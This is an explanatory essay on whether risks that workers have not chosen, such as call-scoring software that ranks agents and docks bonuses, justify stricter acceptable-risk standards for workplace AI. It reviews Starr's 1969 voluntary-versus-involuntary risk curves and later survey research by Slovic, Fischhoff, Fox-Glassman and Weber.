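# Should Involuntary Exposure Tighten Acceptable Risk Levels for Workplace AI?

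## What are involuntary risk and workplace AI, and what would a stricter standard change?

Involuntary risk, also known as imposed risk, is a chance of harm that a person did not choose or could avoid only by giving up a lot. Workplace AI is artificial intelligence that an employer deploys to manage staff, help them do their work, or work beside them. The employer usually chooses the system, so employees bear the risk of its errors without having chosen it. Risk researchers have argued for decades about whether people demand more safety from dangers they did not choose, and whether regulators should set stricter standards if they do. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr put the difference at roughly a thousandfold. For workplace AI, the question is whether a system should have to meet a stricter standard because the people it affects had no say in it.

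### A call centre

In a hypothetical call centre, 400 agents answer the phone for an insurance company. Until last spring, a supervisor listened to five of each agent's calls a month and filled in a form. Then the operations director bought software that transcribes every call, scores it out of 100 for accuracy, courtesy and tone, and ranks the agents each month. Agents in the bottom tenth lose that month's bonus, and a long run of low rankings can lead to dismissal. The agents learned of this at a team meeting two weeks before the launch.

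The director chose the system based on a vendor's demonstration. The company gains, since it pays for fewer supervisors' hours and can spot recurring problems across thousands of calls. Some agents gain too, because scoring every call removes the luck of which calls a supervisor samples. If one in ten of an agent's calls goes badly, a sample of five has a 41% chance of including at least one bad call. So when a supervisor samples five calls from each of two such agents, nearly half the time one agent has a bad call in the sample and the other doesn't. But scoring every call can introduce a worse error. If the software takes four points off for a Glaswegian accent, it does so on every call, and scoring more calls doesn't average the error out. The agents, not the director, bear that error through lost pay, stress and perhaps a lost job.

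Real call centres look much like this one. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, where software infers a speaker's mood. Union representatives at eight call centres told them that the scores can move variable pay by up to 40%, a figure that comes from interviews, not payrolls. In October 2026 a British employer, Co-op Legal Services, publicly defended its own system. bdnews24.com reported in *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) that the company's AI scores every customer call. Rose (2026) reported in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* that workers called the practice "oppressive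 and dystopian", a description the company rejected.

### Degrees of involuntariness

Involuntariness is a matter of degree. It depends on what people know about a risk, what alternatives they have, how much control they keep and what they would lose by avoiding it. Nobody forced the agents to take the job, and they could resign, but it would be odd to conclude that they chose the scoring software. It would also be odd to treat their exposure as being as involuntary as that of someone whose drinking water a factory has secretly poisoned.

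To choose a risk, a person must first know about it. UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, reports in *Algorithmic management* that 34% of respondents to its survey did not know whether their workplace used this kind of software. Most respondents worked in information technology and telecoms, so the figure does not represent Europe's workforce, but one would expect people in those fields to notice such software. Even workers who know that a system exists may not know how often it errs, and the director may not know either.

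An alternative counts only if it is free of the risk. An agent who quits over the recording and joins another call centre gains little if the new employer records too. If the 81.3% that Pannini and Benassi found is roughly right for the sector, most moves within telecoms and finance would be to employers that also record. Control is what a person can do to reduce a risk while still exposed to it. An agent who can see why a call scored 43 and can get a manager to listen to it again has some control, while one who sees only a rank has almost none. The cost of avoidance, or exit cost, is what a worker loses by leaving the job, or by staying and refusing the system.

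How voluntary a risk is can vary a lot between people at neighbouring desks. One call-centre agent is 23, lives with her parents and has two other job offers. Another supports three children in a town where the call centre is the largest employer. A third joined after the scoring software launched, had it explained at his interview and signed anyway. All three face the same error rate, but the risk is much less voluntary for the second than for the others. This makes it hard to write rules, since a company cannot easily set a different error rate for each agent.

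We can isolate what involuntariness adds by changing only whether agents have a choice. Suppose the company let each agent choose every year, without penalty, between the software and the old five-call review, with the same bonus at stake. Agents who chose the software would face the same chance of a wrong score as they do when it is compulsory. Someone who would still hold the compulsory version to a stricter standard than the optional one believes that choice matters in its own right. If they would hold both versions to the same strict standard, they are worried about the size of the harm or the number of errors, and don't need to mention consent. The two worries are easy to confuse because the systems that staff cannot refuse are often the ones that affect pay and discipline.

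### Managers, tools and machines

How much choice a worker has also depends on what the AI does.

The scoring software is an example of algorithmic management, which means using software, including AI, to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to support decisions on pay, discipline or dismissal. The worker is exposed to such a system through her employment contract, and because she does not operate it, she cannot avoid it by declining to use it. The category includes tools that only make recommendations to a human manager, and software that does not use AI. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, measures it by whether employees are subject to computer programs that monitor performance, allocate tasks and schedule work. Digital devices already allocate the working time of 24% of EU workers, according to Social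 Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*.

Staff have more control over a tool they use in their own work, such as a program that drafts letters or writes code. They see its output before anyone else does, and they can correct it or quietly work around it. Their choice about using it varies, from a program they may ignore to one they must open every morning. A manager can also make an officially optional tool compulsory in practice by setting a target that nobody could reach without it. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes a version of this problem in which employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes staff faster, while staff spend considerable time checking and correcting what it produces.

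Other workplace AI controls machines that share a space with people, such as warehouse robots that carry shelves. The main danger is physical injury, and the risk depends on where someone is standing. An agency cleaner who has never touched the controls is at risk as soon as she walks down the aisle. Individual refusal does little here, because a warehouse cannot slow its robots for one picker without slowing them for everybody. The call centre, by contrast, could return one objecting agent to human review and leave the other 399 as they were. Any control over the risk in the warehouse comes from shared protections such as fences, speed limits and stop buttons.

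A single product can fall into more than one of these categories. If the call-centre software also suggested answers to agents during calls, it would be both a tool for them and a means of supervising them.

### How many workplaces

The most recent European figures on AI adoption come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a short poll that the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-cap companies, the next size up, but not the largest employers. Of these firms, 42% use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to, according to the Commission's text in EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026).

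In the same survey, 36% of the firms that already use the technology use it to monitor performance and productivity. The Commission's wording makes this sound like a share of all the firms interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives it as a share of users. This must be right, because 47% named customer service as a use and only 42% of firms use the systems at all. About 15% of all surveyed firms (36% of 42%) therefore monitor performance this way, which is still a lot of firms. Most users also described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated.

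The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. The similarity to the 42% of firms is a coincidence, because this figure comes from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which covered workers rather than companies. A Eurobarometer poll put the share of workers at 51.3%. Given the nine-point gap between the surveys, a sensible estimate is that about half of EU workers have software managing some part of their work, and much of that software may not be AI.

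In the United States, Gallup tracks how often employees use AI themselves. As of August 2026, 53% used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gallup surveyed a random sample of employed adults from its standing panel and weighted the results to match the population. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup article from November, adds that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing. None of this shows whether employees have to use AI. About half (49%) say their organisation has brought in AI, well above the 32% who use it at least a few times a week, which suggests that many people with access are free not to use it or have no use for it. Gallup's question also misses the call-centre agents almost entirely, because an agent whose every call goes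 through the scoring software, but who never opens an AI program herself, could truthfully answer that she does not use AI at work.

The best evidence on how many workers are required to use AI comes from a single American state. Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* describes a survey of 1,728 residents, conducted between 30 July and 18 August 2025, in which 28% of employed respondents said their job requires them to use AI. That percentage is based on fewer than 1,728 people, since not all respondents were employed. A banner from FAIR Act NJ (2026), a union campaign for a state bill on workplace AI, gives the share as a third of New Jerseyans. The campaign cites no source, and if it used the Rutgers survey, it rounded up and dropped the word "employed".

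The Rutgers numbers only partly fit the idea that AI is forced on workers with little power. Among employed adults, 41% use AI for work at least weekly, so at least 13% do so without being required to. The requirement is most common among people with graduate degrees, at 44%, and they are probably not the workers with the fewest other options. However, a survey about using AI tools doesn't show how much choice people have when software schedules or scores them.

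### Tightening

Safety regulations often limit individual risk, which is one person's chance of a stated harm in a stated period. The harm is commonly death and the period a year, but the idea also works for less serious harms. Suppose that in a year 12 of the 400 agents wrongly lose a bonus because the software misjudged their calls. The average individual risk is 12 in 400, or 3% a year, but this average can hide large differences between agents. If 40 of the agents have a strong regional accent and 8 of the 12 errors affect them, their risk is 20%, while everyone else's is about 1%.

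Acceptable risk is the level at which a decision-maker or a society requires no further reduction, given the benefits and costs. Suppose a manager's review of every bottom-tenth ranking would cut the 12 wrongful losses to 4, for £20,000 a year. A second, independent review would cut the 4 to 3, for another £60,000. The first review costs £2,500 for each wrongful loss it prevents, and the second costs £60,000. If the company pays for only the first, it has set the acceptable risk at 4 in 400, or 1% a year. A risk can be acceptable in this sense even if the people exposed to it have never accepted it.

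The simplest way to tighten a standard is to lower the permitted rate of harm. Under a limit of 3 in 400, the company would have to pay for the second review or find better software.

A regulator could instead keep the same limit and ask for stronger evidence before launch. If a rule allowed the software to misjudge at most 1% of calls, a tester would need about 300 randomly chosen calls without a mistake to show compliance with 95% confidence. Software that misjudged exactly 1% of calls would have only about a 5% chance of judging 299 calls correctly. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 calls without a mistake, so a stricter limit gives less protection than it appears to unless the test is also larger. If the employer had to show compliance separately for each accent, it would need that many calls from each group.

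Added safeguards can stop some of the software's errors from affecting workers' pay, even if its error rate stays the same. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before introducing a system and for as long as they use it, guarantee independent human review, and suspend systems that prove harmful. Under the New Jersey bill, as summarized by FAIR Act NJ, workers would learn what quotas apply to them and have a way to challenge automated decisions. How much such measures achieve depends on who carries them out. Pannini and Benassi found that agents in some call centres could get a manager to review a bad score, while agents in others struggled to, and that many managers had only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. A reviewer who does not know what a score measures may approve it anyway.

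A ban prohibits a use whatever its error rate. Aloisi and De Stefano propose banning intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity. A limit on errors would not resolve the objection to union monitoring, because software that identified union organisers with perfect accuracy would be more objectionable than software that kept getting them wrong. Bans also remove the benefits of a use. If the law prohibited call scoring, the 400 agents would go back to the supervisor and the five calls.

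A worker's complaint determines which of these measures would help her. An agent who lost a bonus because of her accent would gain from better testing or a proper review. If she objects that nobody asked her, a lower error rate would not address her complaint, and she would need a say before the purchase. The workers and representatives in Pannini and Benassi's research had both complaints, and in many of their workplaces consultation began only after management had decided to adopt the system.

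## Do people accept a thousand times more risk when they choose it?

The thousandfold figure comes from an article that Chauncey Starr published in *Science* in 1969, when he was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr wanted to know how many accidental deaths American society would accept in return for the benefits of a technology. He looked up how many people were already dying from various activities and took the record as evidence of what the public had been willing to accept. A preference inferred this way, from what people do rather than what they say, is called a revealed preference.

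### Starr's method

Starr needed two numbers for every activity, one for risk and one for benefit. He measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure. Suppose 100,000 people each ski for 50 hours a year, and five of them die. Together they ski for 5 million hours, so the risk is one death per million person-hours. With an hourly rate, he could compare a sport that takes up a few weekends with an electricity supply that is on all year.

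He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities, he assumed the benefit was proportional to what the average participant spends, which makes sense if people don't pay more for a pastime than it is worth to them. For involuntary ones, he estimated how much the activity adds to a person's annual income.

He then plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic axes, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. Starr read the slope of both curves as roughly three, which means that risk rose with about the cube of benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk. The curves were parallel, and at every level of benefit the voluntary risk was about 1,000 times the involuntary risk.

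If voluntary risk is *a* × B³ and involuntary risk is *b* × B³, where B is the benefit, dividing the first by the second gives *a*/*b*, a single number. B cancels only if both exponents are the same.

Starr reported that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also reported that the acceptable level of risk seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, and that the death rate from disease seemed to act as a psychological yardstick for other risks. He based this last idea partly on cars. As driving spread through the American population, its hourly death rate fell, then levelled off close to the rate from disease. In the late 1960s, about 1% of Americans died each year, mostly from disease, or about one death per million person-hours.

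The method assumes that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns in the deaths that technology causes, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes both assumptions from the original article. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr also assumed that trial and error had brought society to an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits. Without that assumption, a death rate is only a record of what has happened so far, and the public may have been unhappy with it all along.

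The factor of 1,000 applies to the risk of death per hour of exposure, not per year. The skiers above run a risk of one in a million per hour for 50 hours, or 5 in 100,000 a year. An involuntary hazard with a thousandth of that hourly risk, but present for all 8,760 hours of the year, carries a yearly risk of about 0.9 in 100,000. The yearly risks differ by a factor of less than six. A regulator who relied on Starr to divide a yearly limit on individual risk by 1,000 could therefore be making a very large mistake, even if every point on his graph were correct.

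Starr was more careful than many who cited him. In all three papers presenting these findings, he called them "interesting points". After the geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticised the work in a newspaper column, Starr complained to him in January 1970 that he had misread it as a case for nuclear power. Starr said he had tried only to describe the balance society had struck in the past, not to establish or advocate any criteria of social value. He called the analysis approximate and exploratory, and noted that he had counted only deaths, while a fuller study would include disabilities and other costs. Otway and Cohen found that later writers often dropped these qualifications and treated the relationships as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

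### Refitting the curves

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen worked on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and IIASA, a research institute outside Vienna, that was reviewing ways of measuring what societies prefer. They were struck by how tidy Starr's results were for such a rough method, so they took the points from his graph unchanged and used a computer to find the power curves that fitted them best.

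The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had not assigned any benefit to natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen left it out and used the other three.

Motor vehicles are an odd fit for the involuntary group. Starr reasoned that driving had begun as a sport and become a necessity, but that is much less true of a Sunday drive than of a commute with no bus. Moving cars to the voluntary group would leave only aviation and electricity, and a line fitted to them would not be evidence of a trend, because a line can pass exactly through any two points.

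With natural hazards excluded, the best fits had risk rising with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8 power for voluntary ones. Neither exponent is close to three. Doubling the benefit would go with about 3.5 times the risk in a voluntary activity and 64 times the risk in an involuntary one. Because the slopes differ, the gap between the two lines varies with benefit, and on Otway and Cohen's graph the lines cross.

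Suppose, as an invented starting point, that the voluntary curve is exactly 1,000 times as high as the involuntary one at a benefit of $400 a year. With Otway and Cohen's powers of 1.8 and 6, each doubling of the benefit multiplies voluntary risk by 2 to the power 1.8 and involuntary risk by 2 to the power 6, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power 4.2, or about 18.

| Annual benefit per person | Voluntary risk as a multiple of involuntary risk |
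|---|---|
| $200 | about 18,000 |
| $400 | 1,000 |
| $800 | 54 |
| $1,600 | 3 |
| $3,200 | 0.16 |

The curves meet at a benefit of about $2,070. Above that, the ranking reverses, and at $3,200 (the bottom row) people would appear to accept about six times more risk from activities they had not chosen. That result is not credible, but it comes from the same two curves as the ratio of 1,000, and there is no good reason to trust one and reject the other. Any single ratio depends on the level of benefit at which the curves are compared, and nothing in the data favours a particular level.

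Otway and Cohen said they had fitted curves only as an impartial test of the cube law, and they did not claim to have found a better one. They wrote that so few points did not really justify fitting curves at all, since moving one point could change the result a great deal. The sixth power is therefore no more credible than the third.

### What is electricity worth?

The positions of the points can also be disputed. Starr estimated the benefit of electric power from how far national income might fall without it. Energy use and gross national product tend to rise together, and about 35% of the energy Americans consumed went into generating electricity. From this he calculated a benefit of about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of gross national product per person. Otway and Cohen instead used official statistics, which put the gross product of the electricity, gas and sanitary services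 industries at $25 billion. Even if electricity accounted for all of it, the benefit would be only about $100 per person.

Neither number is obviously right, and Otway and Cohen didn't choose between them. The lower one reflects what the industry earns, and most households would pay more than that to avoid losing electricity. The higher one includes little adjustment for what people would use instead, such as more gas or steam-powered machines. The real benefit is probably somewhere in between, but that range is wide.

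A cube law turns a tenfold change in benefit into a thousandfold change in risk. If electricity's benefit drops from $1,000 to $100 and its death rate stays the same, a cubic curve through that point rises by a factor of 10³ at every level of benefit. One debatable choice about electricity's benefit can therefore shift the curve by the entire gap between Starr's two curves, which is the effect he was trying to measure. A curve fitted to electricity, cars and aviation together would move less, because the points for cars and aviation would stay where they are.

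Sloppy data could explain even a thousandfold difference, because Starr's comparison depends on estimates of benefits as much as on counts of deaths. The accident statistics may be off by only a factor of two or three, but the errors in the benefit estimates can be much larger.

### The cube and the yardstick

Starr's other two findings did not hold up either. He had found that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their hourly wage, the same cube law he saw in the graph of activities. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for the work, not the danger. They subtracted $2.00 an hour, their estimate of the basic rate in coal mining in 1967, and found that accident rates rose roughly in proportion to the remainder.

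The same mining data can fit either a cube law for the whole wage or a straight line for the danger money, meaning the part of the wage above $2.00. Going from a wage of $2.50 to one of $4.00 multiplies the cube of the wage by 4.1 and the danger money by 4, and the figures are too rough to distinguish the two. The $2.00 baseline is also doubtful, because it makes danger money half of a $4.00 wage, while the wage-setting manuals that Otway and Cohen cite attribute at most 10% of pay to hazards. Otway and Cohen also report that when Connolly and Mazur added more mining industries and more American states, the data no longer justified inferring any relationship between wages and accidents.

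Otway and Cohen pointed out that during the decades when car use grew about sevenfold, disposable income per person grew about fourfold after inflation. Perhaps more people drove because they could afford cars. Otway and Cohen offered this only as a reminder that two trends can be correlated for many reasons, and Starr hadn't claimed to show a cause. But if income explains the spread of cars, the levelling-off near the disease rate is not evidence of a public judgement about acceptable risk.

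### Why voluntariness?

In 1979 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein made their own comparison of the risks and benefits of 25 activities and technologies. Two of these, handguns and large construction projects, did not fit clearly under either "voluntary" or "involuntary". We would expect this if involuntariness is a matter of degree, but it's a problem for a method that has to put every activity on one curve or the other.

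They also objected more generally that Starr could have sorted activities by many other variables, such as how familiar they are, how much control people have, how soon the harm arrives, or how many die at once. He sorted them by voluntariness and got two neat curves, but voluntariness may have ended up in the analysis because it happened to produce a pattern.

If a researcher ranks eight activities by how much risk people run for a given benefit, then divides them into two groups of four by an attribute that has no bearing on risk, the chance that the four riskiest all end up in the same group is 1 in 35. That is rare enough that the result would look like a discovery. But if the researcher tries ten such attributes, each unrelated to the others, the chance that at least one separates the four riskiest activities from the other four is about one in four.

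Voluntariness is a natural variable to try first, so Starr may not have searched for one that fit his data. But because his graph suggests the hypothesis, it cannot also test it. A proper test would fix the variable in advance and use activities other than the ones that suggested it. Even if the gap is real, choice might not be the cause. Slovic and colleagues note that people tend to rate voluntary hazards as more controllable and better known too, so a graph split by voluntariness is also partly split by control and knowledge.

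### What accident records can reveal

Starr's method would have had problems even with 200 activities and undisputed benefits, and Otway and Cohen describe several of them. Attitudes change, partly because of technology, so the preferences of 1950 may be a poor guide to those of 1975. People act on the risks they perceive, but the records contain only the deaths that occurred. People also act on the information they have at the time. Someone who started smoking in 1940, before the evidence on lung cancer was in, revealed a liking for cigarettes, not a willingness to run a high risk of cancer. Physical danger may not be what matters most to people either, since they also take up new technologies for prestige and other social reasons.

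The involuntary half of the graph has a further problem. Choosing to ski is at least some evidence of what risk a person will accept, but someone who lives near a power station may never have decided anything. Electricity's low death rate reflects the choices of the companies that build the plants and the officials who license them, and those choices may have little to do with how the neighbours feel about imposed risk. Starr himself observed that the need to protect an expensive plant can require more safety than public acceptance does. If so, electricity is safe partly because power stations are expensive, and its low death rate is weak evidence that the public insists on more safety when it has no choice.

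The same reasoning applies to workplace AI. If all 400 agents in the call centre still turn up to work a year after the scoring software arrives, that does not show they find its error rate acceptable.

The one real strength of revealed preference, and the reason it has lasted, is that it studies decisions with consequences. In Starr's data, people spent their own money on skiing and flying, and governments that demanded safer technology had to find someone to pay for it. A survey respondent can say that electricity should be ten times safer without having to pay for it. Otway and Cohen criticised the method but saw an obvious advantage in its use of actual decisions, which avoids the artificiality of the laboratory. They planned to keep using it, with more variables and with theories of behaviour to help interpret the results. Fischhoff and his colleagues responded to the same doubts about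 the method by asking people directly, in a survey they published in 1978.

I would be a mistake to conclude that choice makes no difference.

 

Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding exposure play an important part in whether people accept a risk, but they called any numerical relationship between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative. That seems the right reading of Starr's data, which don't provide a usable multiplier. It is plausible that people tolerate more risk when they choose it, but because the curves cross, even this claim rests more on common sense than on his graph.

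The missing multiplier would greatly affect a deployment standard. A tester could check the rule that call-scoring software may misjudge at most 1% of calls by running about 300 calls and finding no mistakes. If compulsory software had to be 1,000 times as accurate as software that agents had chosen, the limit would fall to 0.001% and the test would need about 300,000 calls. With the factor of 3 from the table, it would need about 900. Starr's data don't show which of these tests is appropriate, and because he counted only deaths, they don't directly apply to a lost bonus.

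## Do surveys and experiments find that involuntariness itself matters?

In a survey published in 1978, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people about risks instead of using accident records, as Starr had. Preferences that people state in a survey or experiment are called expressed preferences. Asking for them deals with one weakness of Starr's method, because researchers can find out directly how much risk a power station's neighbours would accept. The 76 respondents came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group that the researchers described as liberal and environmentally minded. The respondents judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.

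Some respondents scored each activity's total benefit to society, and others scored its risk of death. The lowest activity got a 10, and one that seemed three times as risky got a 30. Everyone then said whether each activity's risk was acceptable. If it was too high, they said how many times safer the activity would have to be, and if it was lower than necessary, how many times riskier it could become. The researchers called the result a risk adjustment factor. A factor of 5 means the activity should be five times safer, and a factor of 0.5 means it could be twice as risky. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives the acceptable risk, so an activity with a perceived risk of 60 and a factor of 5 has an acceptable risk of 12.

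Respondents also rated every activity on nine seven-point scales, one of which measured how voluntarily people take on the risk. The others measured how soon the harm arrives, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, how much control a person has, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much dread it causes, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

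In 1978, participants judged half of the time that an activity should be safer, and only a tenth of the time that it could be riskier. Acceptable risk rose somewhat with benefit. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This gave Starr some support, since people seemed to accept more risk from things they found useful. There was less support for his claim about voluntariness, which had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.08). Slovic and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also affect which risks people accept.

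### The survey again, 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with the same 30 activities and nearly the same wording. In August 2013, they recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 75 who passed checks that they were reading the instructions. Participants took about 90 minutes on average and earned $3. Each gave 270 ratings for the characteristics alone, so fatigue likely affected some answers.

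The new participants ranked the activities much as the Oregonians had, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. But they judged the present risk acceptable in 66% of cases, up from 40%, and wanted more safety in only 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is most likely because many of the activities had become safer, although they also note that the League's members may have had stricter standards.

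The link between benefit and acceptable risk did not recur. Both correlations were slightly negative (−0.19 and −0.12), and neither was statistically significant. This matters for the argument about voluntariness because Starr's claim was about how much risk people accept *for a given benefit*. If acceptable risk doesn't depend on benefit at all, there are no risk-benefit curves for voluntary and involuntary activities to compare.

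Fox-Glassman and Weber don't report how well voluntariness by itself predicts acceptable risk, but a reader can calculate it from the average ratings they publish for all 30 activities. The correlation between involuntariness and acceptable risk is −0.09 for the group that had scored risks and −0.12 for the group that had scored benefits. People accepted slightly less risk from involuntary activities, as Starr would have predicted, but voluntariness accounts for about 1% of the differences in acceptable risk between activities.

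The adjustment factors support the same conclusion. On average, participants wanted the ten most voluntary activities to be about 1.6 times safer and the ten least voluntary to be about 1.7 times safer. Both groups of participants gave almost exactly the same averages.

These results do not refute Starr's factor of 1,000. He measured deaths per hour of exposure, while the participants scored an activity's total risk on a scale with no fixed units, and their average scores did not spread widely enough for a thousandfold difference to appear. The survey also covered only 30 activities. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, though it would probably have detected a large one.

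### Skiing and pesticides

Some individual answers are hard to reconcile with any theory about choice. The table lists six activities with their average involuntariness rating (7 is the most involuntary) and the risk adjustment factor from each group of participants.

| Activity | Involuntariness | Factor (people who scored risks) | Factor (people who scored benefits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.57 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
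| Smoking | 1.66 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.04 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Pesticides | 4.57 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Participants rated skiing the most voluntary of all 30 activities, but one group thought it should be 12 times safer. They rated pesticides the second most involuntary, after nuclear power, but the same group thought pesticides could be about 1.4 times riskier. If people held imposed risks to a stricter standard and nothing else mattered, the group would have wanted pesticides to be safer and accepted more risk from skiing.

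The skiing figure is odd enough to doubt. The factors are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of extreme answers. If half the group had been content with skiing as it is, the other half would have had to want it about 146 times safer to produce the average of 12.1. The same people gave skiing a risk score of 29, below the average of 35 for all activities, and thought handguns needed hardly any change. The skiing figure seems at least as likely to come from a misunderstanding of the question or an error in the published table as from a strong public demand for safer skiing.

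Leaving out skiing and pesticides changes the correlation for that group from −0.09 to about −0.25, which would still explain only 6% of the variation. Removing the two points that fit a hypothesis worst is also bad practice, because it makes any hypothesis appear to fit better.

The acceptable-risk score also has a flaw. Most participants accepted most risks as they were, so the adjustment factor is often close to 1, and dividing by it barely changes the perceived risk. Handguns have the highest acceptable-risk score, at 68 in one group and 74 in the other, mainly because participants considered them very dangerous and didn't ask for them to be safer. Some may have meant that the danger is worth it, while others may have thought that nothing could be done or that asking for handguns to be "three times safer" makes little sense.

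### Choice, control and knowledge

A bigger obstacle is confounding, which occurs when the factor a researcher wants to study varies with another factor that could produce the same result. Starr's graph had this problem because people tend to know more about the risks they choose and have more control over them. The surveys have the same problem.

These properties are closely correlated in the ratings. In the 2013 data, the correlation between involuntariness and control was −0.80, so risks rated as less voluntary also tended to be rated as less controllable. The two ratings share nearly two thirds of their variation (0.80² = 0.64). Involuntary risks also tended to be rated as newer and less well known to the people exposed, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.64 in absolute value.

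Statisticians can sometimes separate such properties with a regression, which estimates the effect of one while holding the others constant. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's regression, each one-point move towards "involuntary" went with a 10.2-point rise in perceived risk when the other eight characteristics were held constant. Starr needed evidence of how much danger people will accept, but this result concerns only how dangerous they think an activity is. In the same regression, each point towards "involuntary" also went with 15.6 more points of perceived benefit. Perhaps, as Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest, society is more willing to impose a risky technology when it is very useful.

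Another reason to be wary of the 10.2 points is that the same regression implies an activity seems riskier when people have more control over it, by 14.7 points for each step on the scale. Most risk researchers would expect the opposite. Coefficients with unexpected signs are common when a regression has nine closely related predictors and only 30 cases.

The survey can't reliably separate choice from control because it includes almost no activities that people don't choose but can control, and statistical methods can't make up for that gap. Eight of the 30 activities had an involuntariness rating above 3.5: nuclear power, pesticides, electric power, food preservatives, surgery, X-rays, vaccinations and antibiotics. All eight scored below average for control.

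That missing combination, compulsory exposure with some control, is common in workplaces, since staff can correct what a compulsory letter-drafting program writes. Conversely, an agent might volunteer for call-scoring software and be unable to challenge a score. A survey that covered both cases would show much more about the effect of choice than one that compares skiing with nuclear power.

### Dread and catastrophe

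In a 1980 paper, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein raised the possibility that voluntariness is irrelevant to acceptable risk. They suspected that people want strict standards for many involuntary hazards because those hazards could kill many people at once. Nuclear power, for example, is the most involuntary and most dreaded activity in the 2013 ratings, and almost the most catastrophic. People who want safer reactors may therefore be worried about a catastrophe and care very little about whether they consented to the risk.

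Later surveys gave this idea some support. Characteristics of risks that rise and fall together usually form two groups, which researchers call factors. One reflects dread and the other reflects how unfamiliar or poorly understood a risk is. Slovic and colleagues report that dread is more important. The higher a hazard scores on it, the more people want its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' judgments of risk follow expected deaths per year much more closely.

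The weight the public gives to dread can have large consequences. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, but it did great damage to the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues argue that an accident can have this effect because people see it as a sign of trouble to come.

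But the replication makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to dread. In 1978, voluntariness had a loading of 0.89 on the "unfamiliar" factor and only 0.03 on dread. (A loading shows how strongly a characteristic goes with a factor, much as a correlation does.) By 2013, the loadings were 0.64 and 0.65, so voluntariness went about equally with both factors. The two surveys are too small to compare these numbers properly. Still, if involuntariness is part of what makes people dread a risk, then statistically controlling for dread also removes some of the effect of having no choice.

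In Fox-Glassman and Weber's analysis, the two factors together explained about a fifth of the differences in acceptable risk between activities. People accepted less risk from unfamiliar activities. They accepted slightly more from dreaded ones, although this result was not statistically significant. Since involuntary activities scored higher on both factors, the two effects largely cancelled out. Commercial aviation also fits the 1980 suggestion poorly, because participants gave it the highest rating for killing many people at once and still thought it could be a little riskier.

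If dread drives demands for safety, most harms from workplace AI would prompt little demand because they would cause little dread. Software that costs 12 agents a bonus harms them one at a time and kills nobody, so they might be fairly relaxed about its error rate even though they had no say in the purchase. Surveys of very different hazards cannot show whether having no choice would still make agents stricter about errors.

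### Keeping the risk the same

A better test would keep the hazard the same and change only whether people have a choice, as in the comparison of compulsory and optional call-scoring software. Economists can measure this with willingness to pay, the most someone would give up for a stated reduction in risk.

Suppose the call-centre agents face a 3% chance each year of wrongly losing a bonus, and a better version of the software would cut it to 2%. A researcher tells a random half of them that the software is compulsory and the other half that they have opted in. On average, the compulsory group would pay £30 a year for the better version and the voluntary group £20. Both groups are buying the same reduction in the same risk, so the extra £10 is a 50% premium for involuntariness. A premium of zero would suggest that agents care about losing a bonus but not about who chose the software.

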